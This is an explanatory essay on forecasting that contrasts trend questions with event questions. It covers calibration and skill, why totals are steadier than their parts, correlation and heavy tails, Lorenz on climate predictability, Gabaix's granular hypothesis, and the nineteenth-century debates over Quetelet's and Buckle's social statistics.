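# Predictable Trends and Unpredictable Events: What Can and Cannot Be Forecast

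## What separates a trend question from an event question?

How well forecasters do depends heavily on what they try to forecast. A trend question is about the level or growth of a quantity that has a record of past values and many contributing causes, such as the population of a country. An event question is about a single occurrence or the decision of a few people, such as whether a war breaks out or who makes a discovery. Subjects such as deaths, solar panels and wars raise both kinds of question.

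It is much easier to forecast how many people in a country will die next year than to forecast which people will. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,072,666 deaths for 2024 and a provisional 3,094,593 for 2025, so using the 2024 figure as a forecast for 2025 would have missed by only 0.7%. *Predicting mortality and visualizing health care spending by predicted mortality in Danes* (Hansen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to forecast individual deaths. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on two thirds of Danish residents aged 65 and over, using two years of records on income, household, hospital contacts, prescriptions and home care, and then estimated each remaining person's risk of dying during 2016. The average predicted risk was 21% for those who died and 3% for those who lived, so the model did distinguish between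 the two groups. But it gave only 0.6% of the people tested a more than even chance of dying that year, while about 3.9% of the whole group died.

The price of a solar module in 2035 can be estimated by extending a long trend, but forecasters disagree widely about which cell design will be inside it. The ITRPV (2026), an annual roadmap that solar manufacturers and research institutes compile together, puts the average price at $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025 and finds that the price has fallen by about 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments since 1976. If annual shipments stayed at their 2025 level for another ten years, cumulative shipments would slightly more than triple, and the same rate of decline would bring the price to about $0.05 per watt in 2025 dollars, though that estimate may turn out to be wrong. Among cell designs, TOPCon overtook the older PERC in 2024, and its most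 likely challenger is the back-contact cell, which had 8 to 10% of the market in 2025. According to TaiyangNews' *Next-Gen Solar Cell Technologies & Projections*, the research firm Exawatt expects back-contact cells to reach 35% by 2029, while the Chinese industry association CPIA expects close to 20% by 2030. The ITRPV projects up to 28%, and only by 2036, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

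How many wars the next decade will bring is a trend question, while whether two named states will fight this spring is an event question. *359 Conflicts Globally*, from the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK), counts 27 wars in 2024 and 28 in 2025. Five of the 28 had not been wars the year before, including the conflicts between Cambodia and Thailand and between Iran and Israel, so the total barely changed even though some of the wars were different. Such totals are not always stable, though. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a conflict database that goes back to 1946, shows that the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the highest in the series.

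### The basic terms

Seven terms recur in any discussion of these questions.

- An aggregate is a total, average or rate over many separate cases. Example: the number of Americans who died in 2025.
- An event is a single dated occurrence. Example: the opening of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989.
- A trend is a sustained direction of change in a measured quantity over time. Example: the fall in solar module prices since 1976.
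- A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Example: 3.9% of older Danes died within a year.
- A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Example: a projection made in 2026 of the population in 2056 has a horizon of 30 years.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the things forecast happen. Example: it rains on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.
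- Forecasting skill is doing better than a simple baseline. Example: a weather service that beats the seasonal average has skill.

Calibration and skill are easy to confuse. A forecaster who gives every older Dane a 3.9% chance of dying within the year is well calibrated and has no skill, because 3.9% is the baseline. A common way to put a number on skill is

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the baseline)

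A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When the baseline is the average of all the outcomes, this score is R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier model of how widely posts spread on Twitter. On average, the model's predictions matched the actual sizes almost exactly (R² of about 0.98), but for individual posts it accounted for only about a third of the variation (R² of about 0.34).

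Skill is also different from accuracy, because it is measured against a baseline. A demographer who forecasts next year's deaths to within 0.7% has been very accurate, but may have done no better than someone who copied last year's number. An analyst who gives some pairs of states a 10% risk of war and others 0.1%, and gets the proportions about right, can have skill without ever predicting that a war would happen. The choice of baseline therefore matters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024).

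Both kinds of question are harder to answer over longer horizons. The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the American population will rise from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, but warns that small errors in the rates of birth, death and migration could compound over those 30 years. Similarly, for event-like questions, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Accuracy falls faster in some subjects than in others, so *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a predictable time horizon, the average length of time over which a forecast stays above a required accuracy. If farmers need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and forecasts stay that accurate for only ten days, spending more on a monthly forecast will not make it useful to them.

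### Four contrasts that often run together

Trend questions differ from event questions in at least four ways, and a question can be easy to forecast in one of these respects and hard in another.

One distinction is between many cases and a single case. The Danish study illustrates it, as does a comparison that Martin and colleagues draw between a comet and a die. Astronomers can predict when a particular comet will return. With a fair die, even a perfect forecaster can only give each face a probability of one sixth, and studying the die further won't improve the forecast for the next throw. But the average of a thousand throws will be close to 3.5, because high and low throws largely cancel out. Social life is more complicated because people, unlike dice, influence one another. Xu and colleagues note that in such systems, researchers may be able to work out the overall statistical relation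 between stimulus and response but still be unable to predict how strong the response to a particular stimulus will be.

How fast something changes is a separate matter from how many cases or contributors it combines. Tetlock and his co-authors re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about what they call slow-motion variables, in this case national borders and the nuclear status of states. To qualify, a variable had to show change in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. A country's border is a single case, with nothing to average over, yet a forecaster who says it will stay where it is will probably be right. The American presidency is also a single case, but nobody could sensibly try to name the president 25 years ahead. A large number of contributors doesn't guarantee slow movement either. The philosopher Daniel Little, in Understanding Society's *Predicting, forecasting, and superforecasting*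 (2016), treats population size as continuous and roughly linear, and the spread of a disease as continuous but with sharp turning points. He classes the stock market as discontinuous, even though a price there sums up the decisions of thousands of traders.

Then there is the difference between how often something happens and when. A structural engineer cannot say on what date a house will slide down a hillside, but can estimate how the risk rises with the steepness of the slope, the soil, the depth of the foundations and the severity of storms. Tetlock and colleagues use this example to introduce the arithmetic of cumulative risk. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent of one another, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

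P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century, but no single year has more than a 1% chance of being the first. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that it will happen and have almost no idea when, whether the forecast is for one house or a thousand. Yan and Rahal (2024) make a related point about a single life in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, where asking whether a person will have a child, instead of when, changes how much of the answer is down to chance.

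The last contrast is between the kind of outcome and its details. In Understanding Society's *Modest predictions in history*, Little considers it defensible to predict that large and deadly technology failures will occur in Europe and the United States within a decade. He does not say which plant or aircraft will fail, or how. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Lohse (2025) discusses in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, is a cleaner case because it involves no dates. The model starts with two types of agent scattered at random on a grid. Each agent has only a weak preference, wanting no more than, say, 70% of its neighbours to belong to the other type. In run after run, the agents sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods. A forecaster can count on this separation, but which type ends up in which corner depends on the random start. The economist Friedrich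 Hayek called forecasts of this sort pattern predictions.

### One happening, several descriptions

Whether a question is about a trend or an event depends partly on how much detail it specifies. "The East German government will lose power before the century is out" is a broad claim about a kind of outcome. "The Berlin Wall will open in November 1989" predicts a dated event. "It will open because a party spokesman improvises an answer at a press conference" adds the sort of detail that nobody knew in advance. Lohse reports the view that no one could have foreseen these developments even in October 1989, but concedes that a sceptic might reply that the collapse was already far advanced by then. Both views can be right if the first is about the day and manner of the collapse and the second is about its general direction.

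In Understanding Society's *Predictions*, Little lists several forms a social prediction can take, including a stated condition at a stated time, a range, a direction of change, and a distribution over a group of cases. Most subjects allow more than one of these. Which cell design will lead the solar market in 2036 is an event-like question, but each design's market share is an aggregate with past data, so one can also ask whether it will rise or fall. Some questions have features of both types. The year in which American deaths first exceed births, 2030 in the CBO projection, is a single date, but it depends on when two slow-moving series cross, so asking for it is a threshold question.

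Broad forecasts are more likely to be right, but they tell the listener less and can be so vague that nobody can settle whether they came true. Tetlock's group therefore applies what it calls the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will this country be a nuclear power?" fails the test, but "Will this country officially declare that it has nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence?" comes much closer to passing.

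### Unpredictable for now, or in principle

When a forecast fails, the reason may be practical: data were missing, the measurements were poor or the model was too crude. Or the outcome may have been unpredictable in principle, so that no possible improvement would have helped. Yan and Rahal set this out by writing the true outcome as

y = f\*(x) + ε

where x stands for every relevant fact, perfectly measured, f\* for the true relation between those facts and the outcome, and ε for whatever chance remains. A working forecaster has only some of the facts, an imperfect record of past outcomes and an approximation to f\*. Errors from those three sources are epistemic, meaning that more knowledge could in theory remove them. The remainder, ε, is aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and stays whatever anyone learns.

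When a forecast fails, it is hard to tell whether the outcome was inherently unpredictable or the forecaster lacked information. Hansen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why so few of the Danes they studied had a high predicted risk of death: death may be random to a considerable degree, illnesses and accidents may have struck after the forecast date, or the registers may have lacked the right information. They cite some evidence that more health indicators would not help much, but leave the question open. Martin and colleagues used simulation to investigate the problem. Their best model of real Twitter data explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. In a simulated network, where they could assume perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, much better prediction was possible for some settings, but small errors in estimating a post's quality sharply reduced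 the best achievable accuracy. If that holds outside the simulation, a limit that better information could in principle remove may be very hard to reduce.

Chaos theory provides a well-known argument for unpredictability in principle. In a chaotic system, arbitrarily small differences at the start grow into large ones, so any measurement error eventually ruins the forecast. The system may still be deterministic, and nothing would be uncertain to the intellect imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knew every force and every position in nature. Lohse grants that chaos would be a real barrier for human beings, who cannot measure anything with absolute precision, but he doubts that anyone has shown that this barrier exists in social life. To establish chaos in the strict sense, researchers need a mathematical model that fits the system and shows this sensitivity, and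 a story about a press conference is not such a model. Without one, the failure to foresee 1989 may be due to the complexity of the situation and to what observers did not know.

Yan and Rahal argue that a researcher can never establish that the remaining error is due only to chance, because nobody can measure ε directly or know what data people will one day be able to collect. In their view, calling an outcome unpredictable means that it cannot be predicted with the data and methods now in use.

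## Why is a total steadier than its parts?

In a large group of people, as in a long run of die throws, most of the chance variation cancels out. According to the law of large numbers, the average of independent cases settles towards its expected value as the number of cases grows.

How fast it settles follows from a fact about variance, which is the average squared distance between a quantity and its expected value. When quantities are independent, their variances add. Suppose that each of n cases has variance σ². The square root, σ, is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical miss for a single case. The sum of all n cases has variance nσ², so its typical miss is σ√n. Dividing by n gives the typical miss of the average:

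σ√n ÷ n = σ/√n

A single throw of a die typically lands about 1.7 away from the expected 3.5. The average of 100 throws typically misses by 0.17, and the average of 10,000 throws by 0.017. Making the average ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many throws.

A total with more parts is harder to predict exactly, even though it is steadier in proportion to its size. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, give the example of ten coin flips, where the best forecast is five heads and the chance of getting exactly five is 24.6%. In a million flips, the best forecast is 500,000 heads, and the chance of getting exactly that number is below 0.1%. The typical miss grows from 1.6 heads to 500, but it shrinks from 32% of the expected number to 0.1%.

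### Counts and the square-root rule

For counts of rare events, such as deaths, the rule is simpler. If each of n people has a small probability p of dying this year, the expected number of deaths is N = np. Each person's outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), which is almost p when p is small. The n variances add up to about N, so the count typically varies by about √N, or 1/√N as a share of the total.

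If a disease causes an average of 10,000 deaths a year in a country, the yearly count will vary by about 100, or 1%. In a village with an average of four deaths a year, the count will vary by about two, or 50%. The village's figures will vary proportionally more from year to year even if its residents face the same risk as everyone else.

American health statisticians apply this rule to death records. The records are complete, so there is no sampling error, but *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, treats the recorded number as one of many that could have arisen under the same circumstances. In one worked example, 565,469 cancer deaths give a rate of 186.0 per 100,000 people, with a 95% interval from 185.5 to 186.5. In another, 50 deaths among girls aged one to four in a small population group give a rate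 of 39.5, with an interval from 29.3 to 52.1. For data up to 2022, the statisticians replaced any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths with an asterisk.

### Shared causes

National death figures vary more than the square-root rule implies because people's deaths are not fully independent. An epidemic, a heatwave or a better treatment changes the risk for many people at once. The United States has about 3.07 million deaths a year, so if deaths were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 1,750, the square root of that number, or 0.06%. But according to the National Center for Health Statistics, the age-adjusted death rate, which allows for changes in the population's age structure, fell 3.8% between 2023 and 2024, from 750.5 to 722.0 per 100,000. Independent chance cannot produce a change that large.

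Correlation measures how far two cases tend to move together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect agreement. If every pair among n cases has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum has n terms of σ², as before, plus n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(mean) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. Adding cases therefore helps only until the first, shared part dominates.

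| Number of cases | Typical miss of the average, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of σ | 14% of σ | 33% of σ |
| 10,000 | 1% of σ | 10% of σ | 32% of σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% of σ | 10% of σ | 32% of σ |

If the correlation between cases is only 0.01, the average of a million cases is no more precise than the average of 100 independent ones. Statisticians call the 100 the effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size* (2014) defines as the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. Under the formula above, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many cases there are.

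A much weaker correlation is enough to make the death rate fluctuate. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. At that rate, the formula implies that yearly swings of 3.8% would be ordinary if the correlation between any two people's deaths were about 1 in 75,000. A correlation that small would show up only in the total, because nobody could detect it by comparing individuals.

The economist Harry Markowitz made the same point about investment in *Portfolio Selection* (1952). He argued, contrary to an earlier theory, that an investor who holds many securities cannot rely on the law of large numbers to deliver almost exactly the expected return, because returns are "too intercorrelated". A portfolio of sixty different railway securities, he noted, is less diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories, since firms in one industry tend to do badly at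 the same time.

Combining forecasts has the same limit. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on its precision is often remarkably low. If the errors of many equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average of all their forecasts is never more precise than the average from two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent.

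Averaging removes what is peculiar to each case and leaves what the cases have in common. Forecasting a large total therefore mostly means forecasting its shared causes, which is easy only when they change slowly.

### Steady counts, unpredictable dates

The square-root rule also applies to events spread over time. A Poisson process models events that occur independently at a steady average rate, λ. Over a period of length T, the expected number of events is λT and the typical variation is √(λT). Textbooks often illustrate the model with Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks.

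Take a kind of event that happens once every five years on average. Fifty years will bring ten of them, give or take about three, and in roughly 73% of fifty-year periods the number will fall between 7 and 13. The wait for the next event is a different matter. The chance of waiting longer than t years is

P(wait > t) = e^(−λt)

which gives a mean wait of five years and a standard deviation of five years as well. There is an 18% chance that the next event comes within a year and a 14% chance that it takes more than ten.

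Because the events are independent, a long quiet spell does not make the next one more likely to come soon. After ten years without an event, the expected wait is still five years. The most likely year for the next event is always the coming one, with a probability of 18%. A forecaster who must name a year therefore does best to name that one, but will usually be wrong.

Large earthquakes behave much like this. Roughly fifteen of magnitude 7 or above occur worldwide each year. A Poisson process with that rate would usually produce between 11 and 19 in a year, and the gaps between them would have a mean and standard deviation of 24 days. The model fits better when seismologists exclude aftershocks, which depend on the earthquake that triggered them. It may also fit the whole world better than a single fault, where the risk may change over time because strain has to build up again after each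 rupture.

### Lorenz's two kinds of predictability

A forecaster who cannot predict the weather on a particular day next winter may still be able to predict something about the winter as a whole. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975), a meteorologist and a founder of chaos theory, treated climate as the statistics of the many states the atmosphere passes through over a long period. He distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about how those statistics will change over time, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. The second is about how they would differ under different conditions, for example if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled.

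Both of these were predictions about climate, but later writers use the terms more broadly. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses "predictability of the first kind" for any forecast of a future state from an initial condition, including an ordinary weather forecast. In this wider sense, predictability of the second kind means working out the range and frequency of states from the conditions that govern them.

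Forecasts that start from current conditions eventually fail because small errors grow. In most of the models Lorenz reviewed, errors doubled every two to four days. Better measurement of the large weather systems would not remove the problem, because motions too small for the models to represent would still disturb those systems. Lorenz estimated that within a day or so these small motions would cause temperature errors of about one degree, which would then double roughly every three days until the forecast was no better than a guess. At that rate, halving an initial error extends the forecast by only three days. He concluded that day-to-day weather forecasting has an absolute limit of a few weeks.

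Weather statistics do not depend on the starting point in the same way. In the data that Makridakis and Taleb use, the temperature in Paris on 1 January averaged 3.9°C from 1900 to 2007, which is a sensible forecast for the same date many years ahead. The errors for individual years ranged from −13 to 8 degrees. Nobody knows years in advance how large the error will be in a given year, but the tilt of the Earth makes it safe to say that January will be colder than July.

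A prediction of the second kind is conditional. Lorenz pointed out that a calculation of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide is a forecast of the next century's climate only if someone also predicts that the concentration will double. Whether it doubles depends on what people do, which averaging over weather cannot predict.

He also denied that averaging makes a series predictable for ever. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Parts of the system that change slowly, such as the temperature of the sea surface or the extent of the ice sheets, extend the range. This is why a forecast that the world will not have entered an ice age a century from now is almost certainly right. The same outside conditions may also allow more than one stable climate. Chance may then determine which one prevails, and knowing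 the conditions would not be enough to predict it.

Lorenz concluded that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If this decade resembles the last one, a forecaster can use the last decade to predict it, but neither is representative of the long run. Daily rain shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Makridakis and Taleb report that it rained in Amsterdam on 50.6% of days between 1971 and 2008, and that forecasting the same as the day before was right 69.4% of the time. That dependence makes tomorrow easier to forecast, but it also makes wet days come in runs, so monthly totals are less steady. If each day depended only on the one before, a month would average out about as well as 14 independent days.

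### When the largest cases dominate

Even with complete independence, averaging can work badly if some cases are enormously larger than the rest. A distribution with a heavy tail is one in which a few very large cases can outweigh all the others together. The usual mathematical form is a power law, in which the chance that a case exceeds size x is

P(S > x) = a·x^(−ζ)

where a is a constant and the exponent ζ (zeta) says how quickly large cases become rare. The smaller ζ is, the heavier the tail. With a million cases and ζ = 3, the largest is typically about 100 times the size of the smallest. With ζ = 1 it is typically about a million times the size.

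When ζ is above 2, the variance is finite and the typical error of the average shrinks as 1/√n. When ζ is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/n^(1 − 1/ζ). When ζ is 1 or below, the expected value is also infinite, so the average does not converge to a finite value, and a new record case occasionally pulls it upwards.

| Exponent ζ | Extra cases needed to cut the error of the average to a tenth |
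|---|---|
| Above 2 | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.2 | 1,000,000 times as many |
| 1 or below | No number is enough |

The number of earthquakes is fairly steady, but the energy they release is not. An earthquake one step up the magnitude scale releases about 32 times as much energy but is only about ten times rarer. Each step therefore contributes about three times as much total energy as the step below, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 2/3. Faults are finite, so earthquake size must have an upper limit, but a single earthquake below that limit can release more energy than decades of smaller ones. The sizes of wars may have a similarly heavy tail.

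A heavy tail is hard to recognise from a short or quiet record. Makridakis and Taleb found that, of 29,339 daily changes in the Dow Jones index of American shares between 1900 and 2007, 184 were more than four standard deviations from the average. There would have been about two if the changes had followed the normal curve, the bell shape that sums of many small independent effects tend to follow. They also mention the Argentine currency, which froze for a decade in the 1990s and then made one large jump. A risk estimate based on the quiet decade would have shown almost no risk.

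### Large firms and national output

The economist Xavier Gabaix proposed the granular hypothesis, that much of the rise and fall in national output comes from the separate fortunes of the largest firms, the "grains" of the economy. He argued that averaging across millions of firms doesn't steady output as much as their number would suggest, because firm sizes have a heavy tail, with a few firms far larger than the rest.

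The argument starts from a simple model. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, assumes that each firm's growth varies independently with standard deviation σ. The variation of total output is then

σ(GDP) = σh

where h is the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares of output. He puts σ at 12% a year, from the productivity growth of the 100 largest American firms. With a million equal firms, h is 0.1% and output varies by only 0.012% a year, far less than the fluctuations of around 1% that economists observe. But census data put the exponent for American firm sizes at about 1.06. In simulations with an exponent of 1, the median value of h was 12%, and output varied by 1.4% a year. A million firms of such unequal sizes are worth about 70 equal ones.

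The result would fail if large firms were well diversified. A firm made up of many independent units would become steadier as it grew, and a firm 64 times larger than another would be only an eighth as volatile. The data Gabaix cites show a much weaker effect, with the larger firm still at least half as volatile as the smaller one. He explains that a new Walmart store is exposed to the same shocks as the rest of Walmart.

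To test the idea, he took the 100 largest American firms outside oil and finance for each year from 1952 to 2008, subtracted the firms' average productivity growth from each firm's own, and weighted what was left by the firm's size. The resulting measure accounted for about a third of the variation in the growth of output per person. Its values over the previous two years also helped forecast growth, accounting for 18.5% of the variation, compared with 10.9% for oil and monetary shocks.

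One of Gabaix's cases is the ten-week strike at General Motors in 1970. The company's sales had equalled 2.47% of national output the year before, and its productivity fell by about 20% relative to its industry. That would have cut national output directly by about 0.5%, or by about 1.5% if the knock-on effects were as large as he estimates from his regressions. Growth that year was three points below average, so the strike may account for half the shortfall. A single firm can matter even more in a smaller economy. Gabaix cites an OECD estimate that Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000.

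Gabaix called this evidence tentative, mainly because it is hard to tell whether a large firm moved the economy or the economy moved the firm. Subtracting average growth solves the problem only if large and small firms respond to common shocks in similar ways, or in ways that the statistical controls capture. His results changed little when he allowed for firm size. But *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) finds that larger firms' growth is more closely correlated with the growth of the whole economy, so some of what looks like the effect of chance events at large firms could come from shocks that many firms share.

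A newer objection concerns how quickly a shock at one firm spreads. Gabaix's calculation assumes that the economy adjusts at once. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) describes experiments in which the economy takes time to return to equilibrium, and the volatility from individual firms is about ten times lower. The arithmetic of unequal sizes still holds, and a strike at a large enough firm will show up in national output. But whether such shocks explain a third of the fluctuations or much less depends on how quickly the economy adjusts, which can't be worked out from the sizes of firms.

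## Did nineteenth-century statisticians find laws of society?

In the early nineteenth century, European governments began to publish yearly figures on acts usually regarded as matters of personal choice. The French Ministry of Justice issued an annual report on the criminal courts, with figures starting in 1825, and readers noticed that many of the totals changed little from year to year. The mathematician Laplace had already remarked on a similar regularity at the Paris post office, where the number of letters undeliverable because of faulty addresses was said to stay about the same each year.

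The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, in *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, translated 1984), drew on the French court reports for these figures:

| France | 1826 | 1827 | 1828 | 1829 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People accused of serious crimes | 6,988 | 6,929 | 7,396 | 7,373 |
| of crimes against persons | 1,907 | 1,911 | 1,844 | 1,791 |
| of crimes against property | 5,081 | 5,018 | 5,552 | 5,582 |
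| Convicted, out of every 100 accused | 62 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Manslaughters | 241 | 234 | 227 | 231 |
| with a rifle | 47 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| with stones | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| by throwing down or drowning | 6 | 16 | 6 | 1 |

The manslaughters astonished Quetelet most. They generally followed unplanned brawls, yet their number barely changed, and he thought that even the weapons were used in the same proportions. The proportions were steady for stones and rifles, but much less so for throwing down or drowning.

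The French lawyer André-Michel Guerry, in *Essay on the Moral Statistics of France* (1833), broke down crime by region, sex, age and season. From 1826 to 1830, women made up 21, 21, 22, 23 and 22% of those accused of theft. People aged 16 to 25 made up 37, 35, 38, 37 and 37%. Guerry wrote that nobody could have predicted harvests or tax receipts in the various parts of France more precisely. But shares can hold steady while the total changes. By his figures, the number of people accused of crimes against persons fell 19%, from 2,069 in 1825 to 1,666 in 1830.

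### The average man and the budget of crime

Quetelet wanted to find laws of society, as astronomers had found laws of planetary motion. Astronomers who measure a star's position many times get slightly different results, which they average to reduce the error. Quetelet averaged people in a similar way. His "average man" was a fictional person with the average height, weight and conduct of a nation, whom he compared to a body's centre of gravity. He attributed individual peculiarities to "accidental" causes, which he thought cancelled out in a large group, leaving the effects of causes that acted on everyone, such as age, sex, climate and institutions.

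Quetelet extended the method from height to conduct by defining the propensity for crime as the probability that a person commits a crime, given similar circumstances. France had about as many men aged 21 to 25 as aged 35 to 40, and over four years the courts tried about five of the younger men for theft for every three of the older. He concluded that their propensities for theft were in the same ratio. He did not think anyone could compare two individuals this way, since both might steal nothing while under observation.

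Quetelet acknowledged that his figures would be worthless unless known crimes were a roughly constant fraction of all crimes, including those that never reached court. He thought this likely as long as the police and courts stayed as active as before, and he took the steadiness of the recorded figures as further evidence. That evidence is weak, because the recorded figures could also stay level if crime rose while the police became less effective.

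The constancy of the totals led Quetelet to his best-known image, a "budget" of prisons and scaffolds that the French nation paid more regularly than its taxes. In an 1835 passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he argued that society contains the germs of all the crimes people will commit, and that the criminal is only its instrument. He found this encouraging because a society could reduce crime by changing its institutions, habits and education.

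Quetelet's comparison with the Low Countries supports the point about institutions. The same penal code applied there, but the courts convicted about 85 of every 100 people accused, against 61 in France. Judges alone decided cases in the Low Countries, while France used juries. Quetelet allowed that prosecutors there might also have brought cases more cautiously. Either way, the steady 61% reflected how one country ran its courts, not a general law of human behaviour.

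Quetelet also forecast that in 1830 about one person in 4,463 would face a serious charge and 61 in 100 of those charged would be convicted. He said he was less confident about 1831 and later years. If the numbers turned out differently, he would conclude that some cause had changed without his noticing. The forecast was therefore testable, but its failure would not count against the principle behind it. In July 1830 a revolution overthrew the French king. Guerry reports that in several departments the courts did not open their last session of the year, so many cases were postponed to 1831. Quetelet could not have predicted this from the earlier court figures.

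### Buckle's laws of history

The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle brought these ideas to a much larger audience in 1857, in the first volume of his history of civilisation in England. He argued that historians had failed to find laws because they studied individuals, whose motives were obscure and whose peculiarities hid the general pattern. He thought the effects of individual will would cancel out over large numbers of people and long periods, revealing the laws that governed society as a whole.

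Buckle's evidence included murders, marriages, letters posted without an address, and suicides. He reported that 266 people killed themselves in London in 1846, and 256, 247, 213 and 229 in the next four years. He concluded that in a given state of society "a certain number of persons must put an end to their own life". He thought individuals' own reasons affected only who would be among them.

Buckle's marriage figures were different because they varied with the price of food. Weddings in England became more common when food was cheap and less common when it was expensive. Buckle inferred that wages and prices governed marriage more than personal feeling did. Such a link allows only a prediction of Lorenz's second kind, and anyone using it to forecast the number of weddings would first have to predict the price of grain.

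### Does a steady rate compel anyone?

Many readers thought Buckle and Quetelet were denying free will. If about 240 Londoners had to kill themselves every year, some of them seemed to have no choice. The German economist Adolph Wagner illustrated this in 1864 by describing an imaginary country whose laws fixed in advance how many people would marry, commit crimes or kill themselves each year. He observed that real countries appeared to produce such numbers without any such laws.

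Buckle's word "must" combines two claims. One is that the number of suicides in a large population under steady conditions will probably be close to last year's. The other is that a quota exists and somebody has to fill it. The figures support only the first. Independent decisions by a million people add up to a fairly steady total even though no one's decision depends on that total. If one person who would have killed himself decides not to, the total is one lower, and nobody else has to take his place.

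Quetelet answered the charge of fatalism in the preface to the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*. He insisted that he expected the same effects only from the same causes. Laws, religion and education were among those causes, so anyone who hoped to reform society needed their effects to be regular. He added that his averages could not be applied to a particular person, just as a life table cannot give the date of someone's death.

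John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *A System of Logic*. For Mill, saying that a person's actions have causes means that someone who knew his character and motives well enough could predict them. A fatalist also believes that the outcome will happen whatever anyone does to prevent it. Mill rejected fatalism because a person's own wishes and efforts are among the causes. In a chapter he added in 1862, he defended Buckle's search for laws of history and regarded the steady statistics as evidence that human conduct has regular causes.

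But Mill did not accept that individuals always cancel out. He argued that the Greeks would not have won at Salamis without the Athenian commander Themistocles. In a war, one person's decision may outweigh those of thousands, whereas a count of suicides gives every person equal weight. Buckle's figures were all counts like this, so they could not show that individuals also cancel out in wars and governments.

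The logician John Venn, in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), raised a problem with applying a rate to an individual. Each person belongs to many classes, and each class has its own rate. Quetelet had put the odds against a Frenchman being charged with a serious crime in a given year at 4,462 to one. But by his own figures, the courts tried about four men for every woman, and the risk was greatest at around age 25. Guerry found one person accused of a crime against persons for every 2,199 inhabitants of Corsica, and one for every 37,014 in the Creuse, in central France. The national rate is useful for forecasting the national total, but it may describe hardly any individual's risk.

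In Germany, the philosopher Moritz Drobisch argued in 1867 that the totals were the result of people's decisions and could not also be the power that produced them. The statistician Gustav Rümelin wrote that he would humbly accept a statistician's odds on his dying within the year, but if the same statistician quoted odds on Rümelin ending up in a criminal court, he would tell him to stick to his trade. Rümelin had good reason to distrust the second number, because he knew things about his own character that the average left out. But he also knew something about his own health, so the same reasoning applies to the odds on his death. In both cases, it is a reason to use a narrower group of people and better information.

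Steady totals are poor evidence for either side of the argument about free will. They would arise if hidden causes fixed every decision, but also if each decision were partly a matter of chance and the probabilities stayed the same.

### From crowds to gases

The argument also influenced physics. According to the historian Theodore Porter, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell came across Quetelet's methods through a review that the astronomer John Herschel published in 1850, which included a derivation of the bell-shaped curve of errors. Maxwell used a very similar derivation in 1860 to work out how speeds vary among the molecules of a gas. He had also read Buckle's book soon after it came out, and thought it bumptious but original.

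Nobody could follow each molecule in a flask, so Maxwell worked with the proportion of molecules moving at each speed, much as a census groups people by age. In 1873 he wrote that the regularities physicists observe in ordinary quantities of matter are of the same kind as those "wondered at by Buckle". But he reached the opposite conclusion to Buckle's. If a gas behaves regularly only because it contains so many molecules, that regularity does not show what any one of them will do, and physics does not prove that individual events are fixed in advance.

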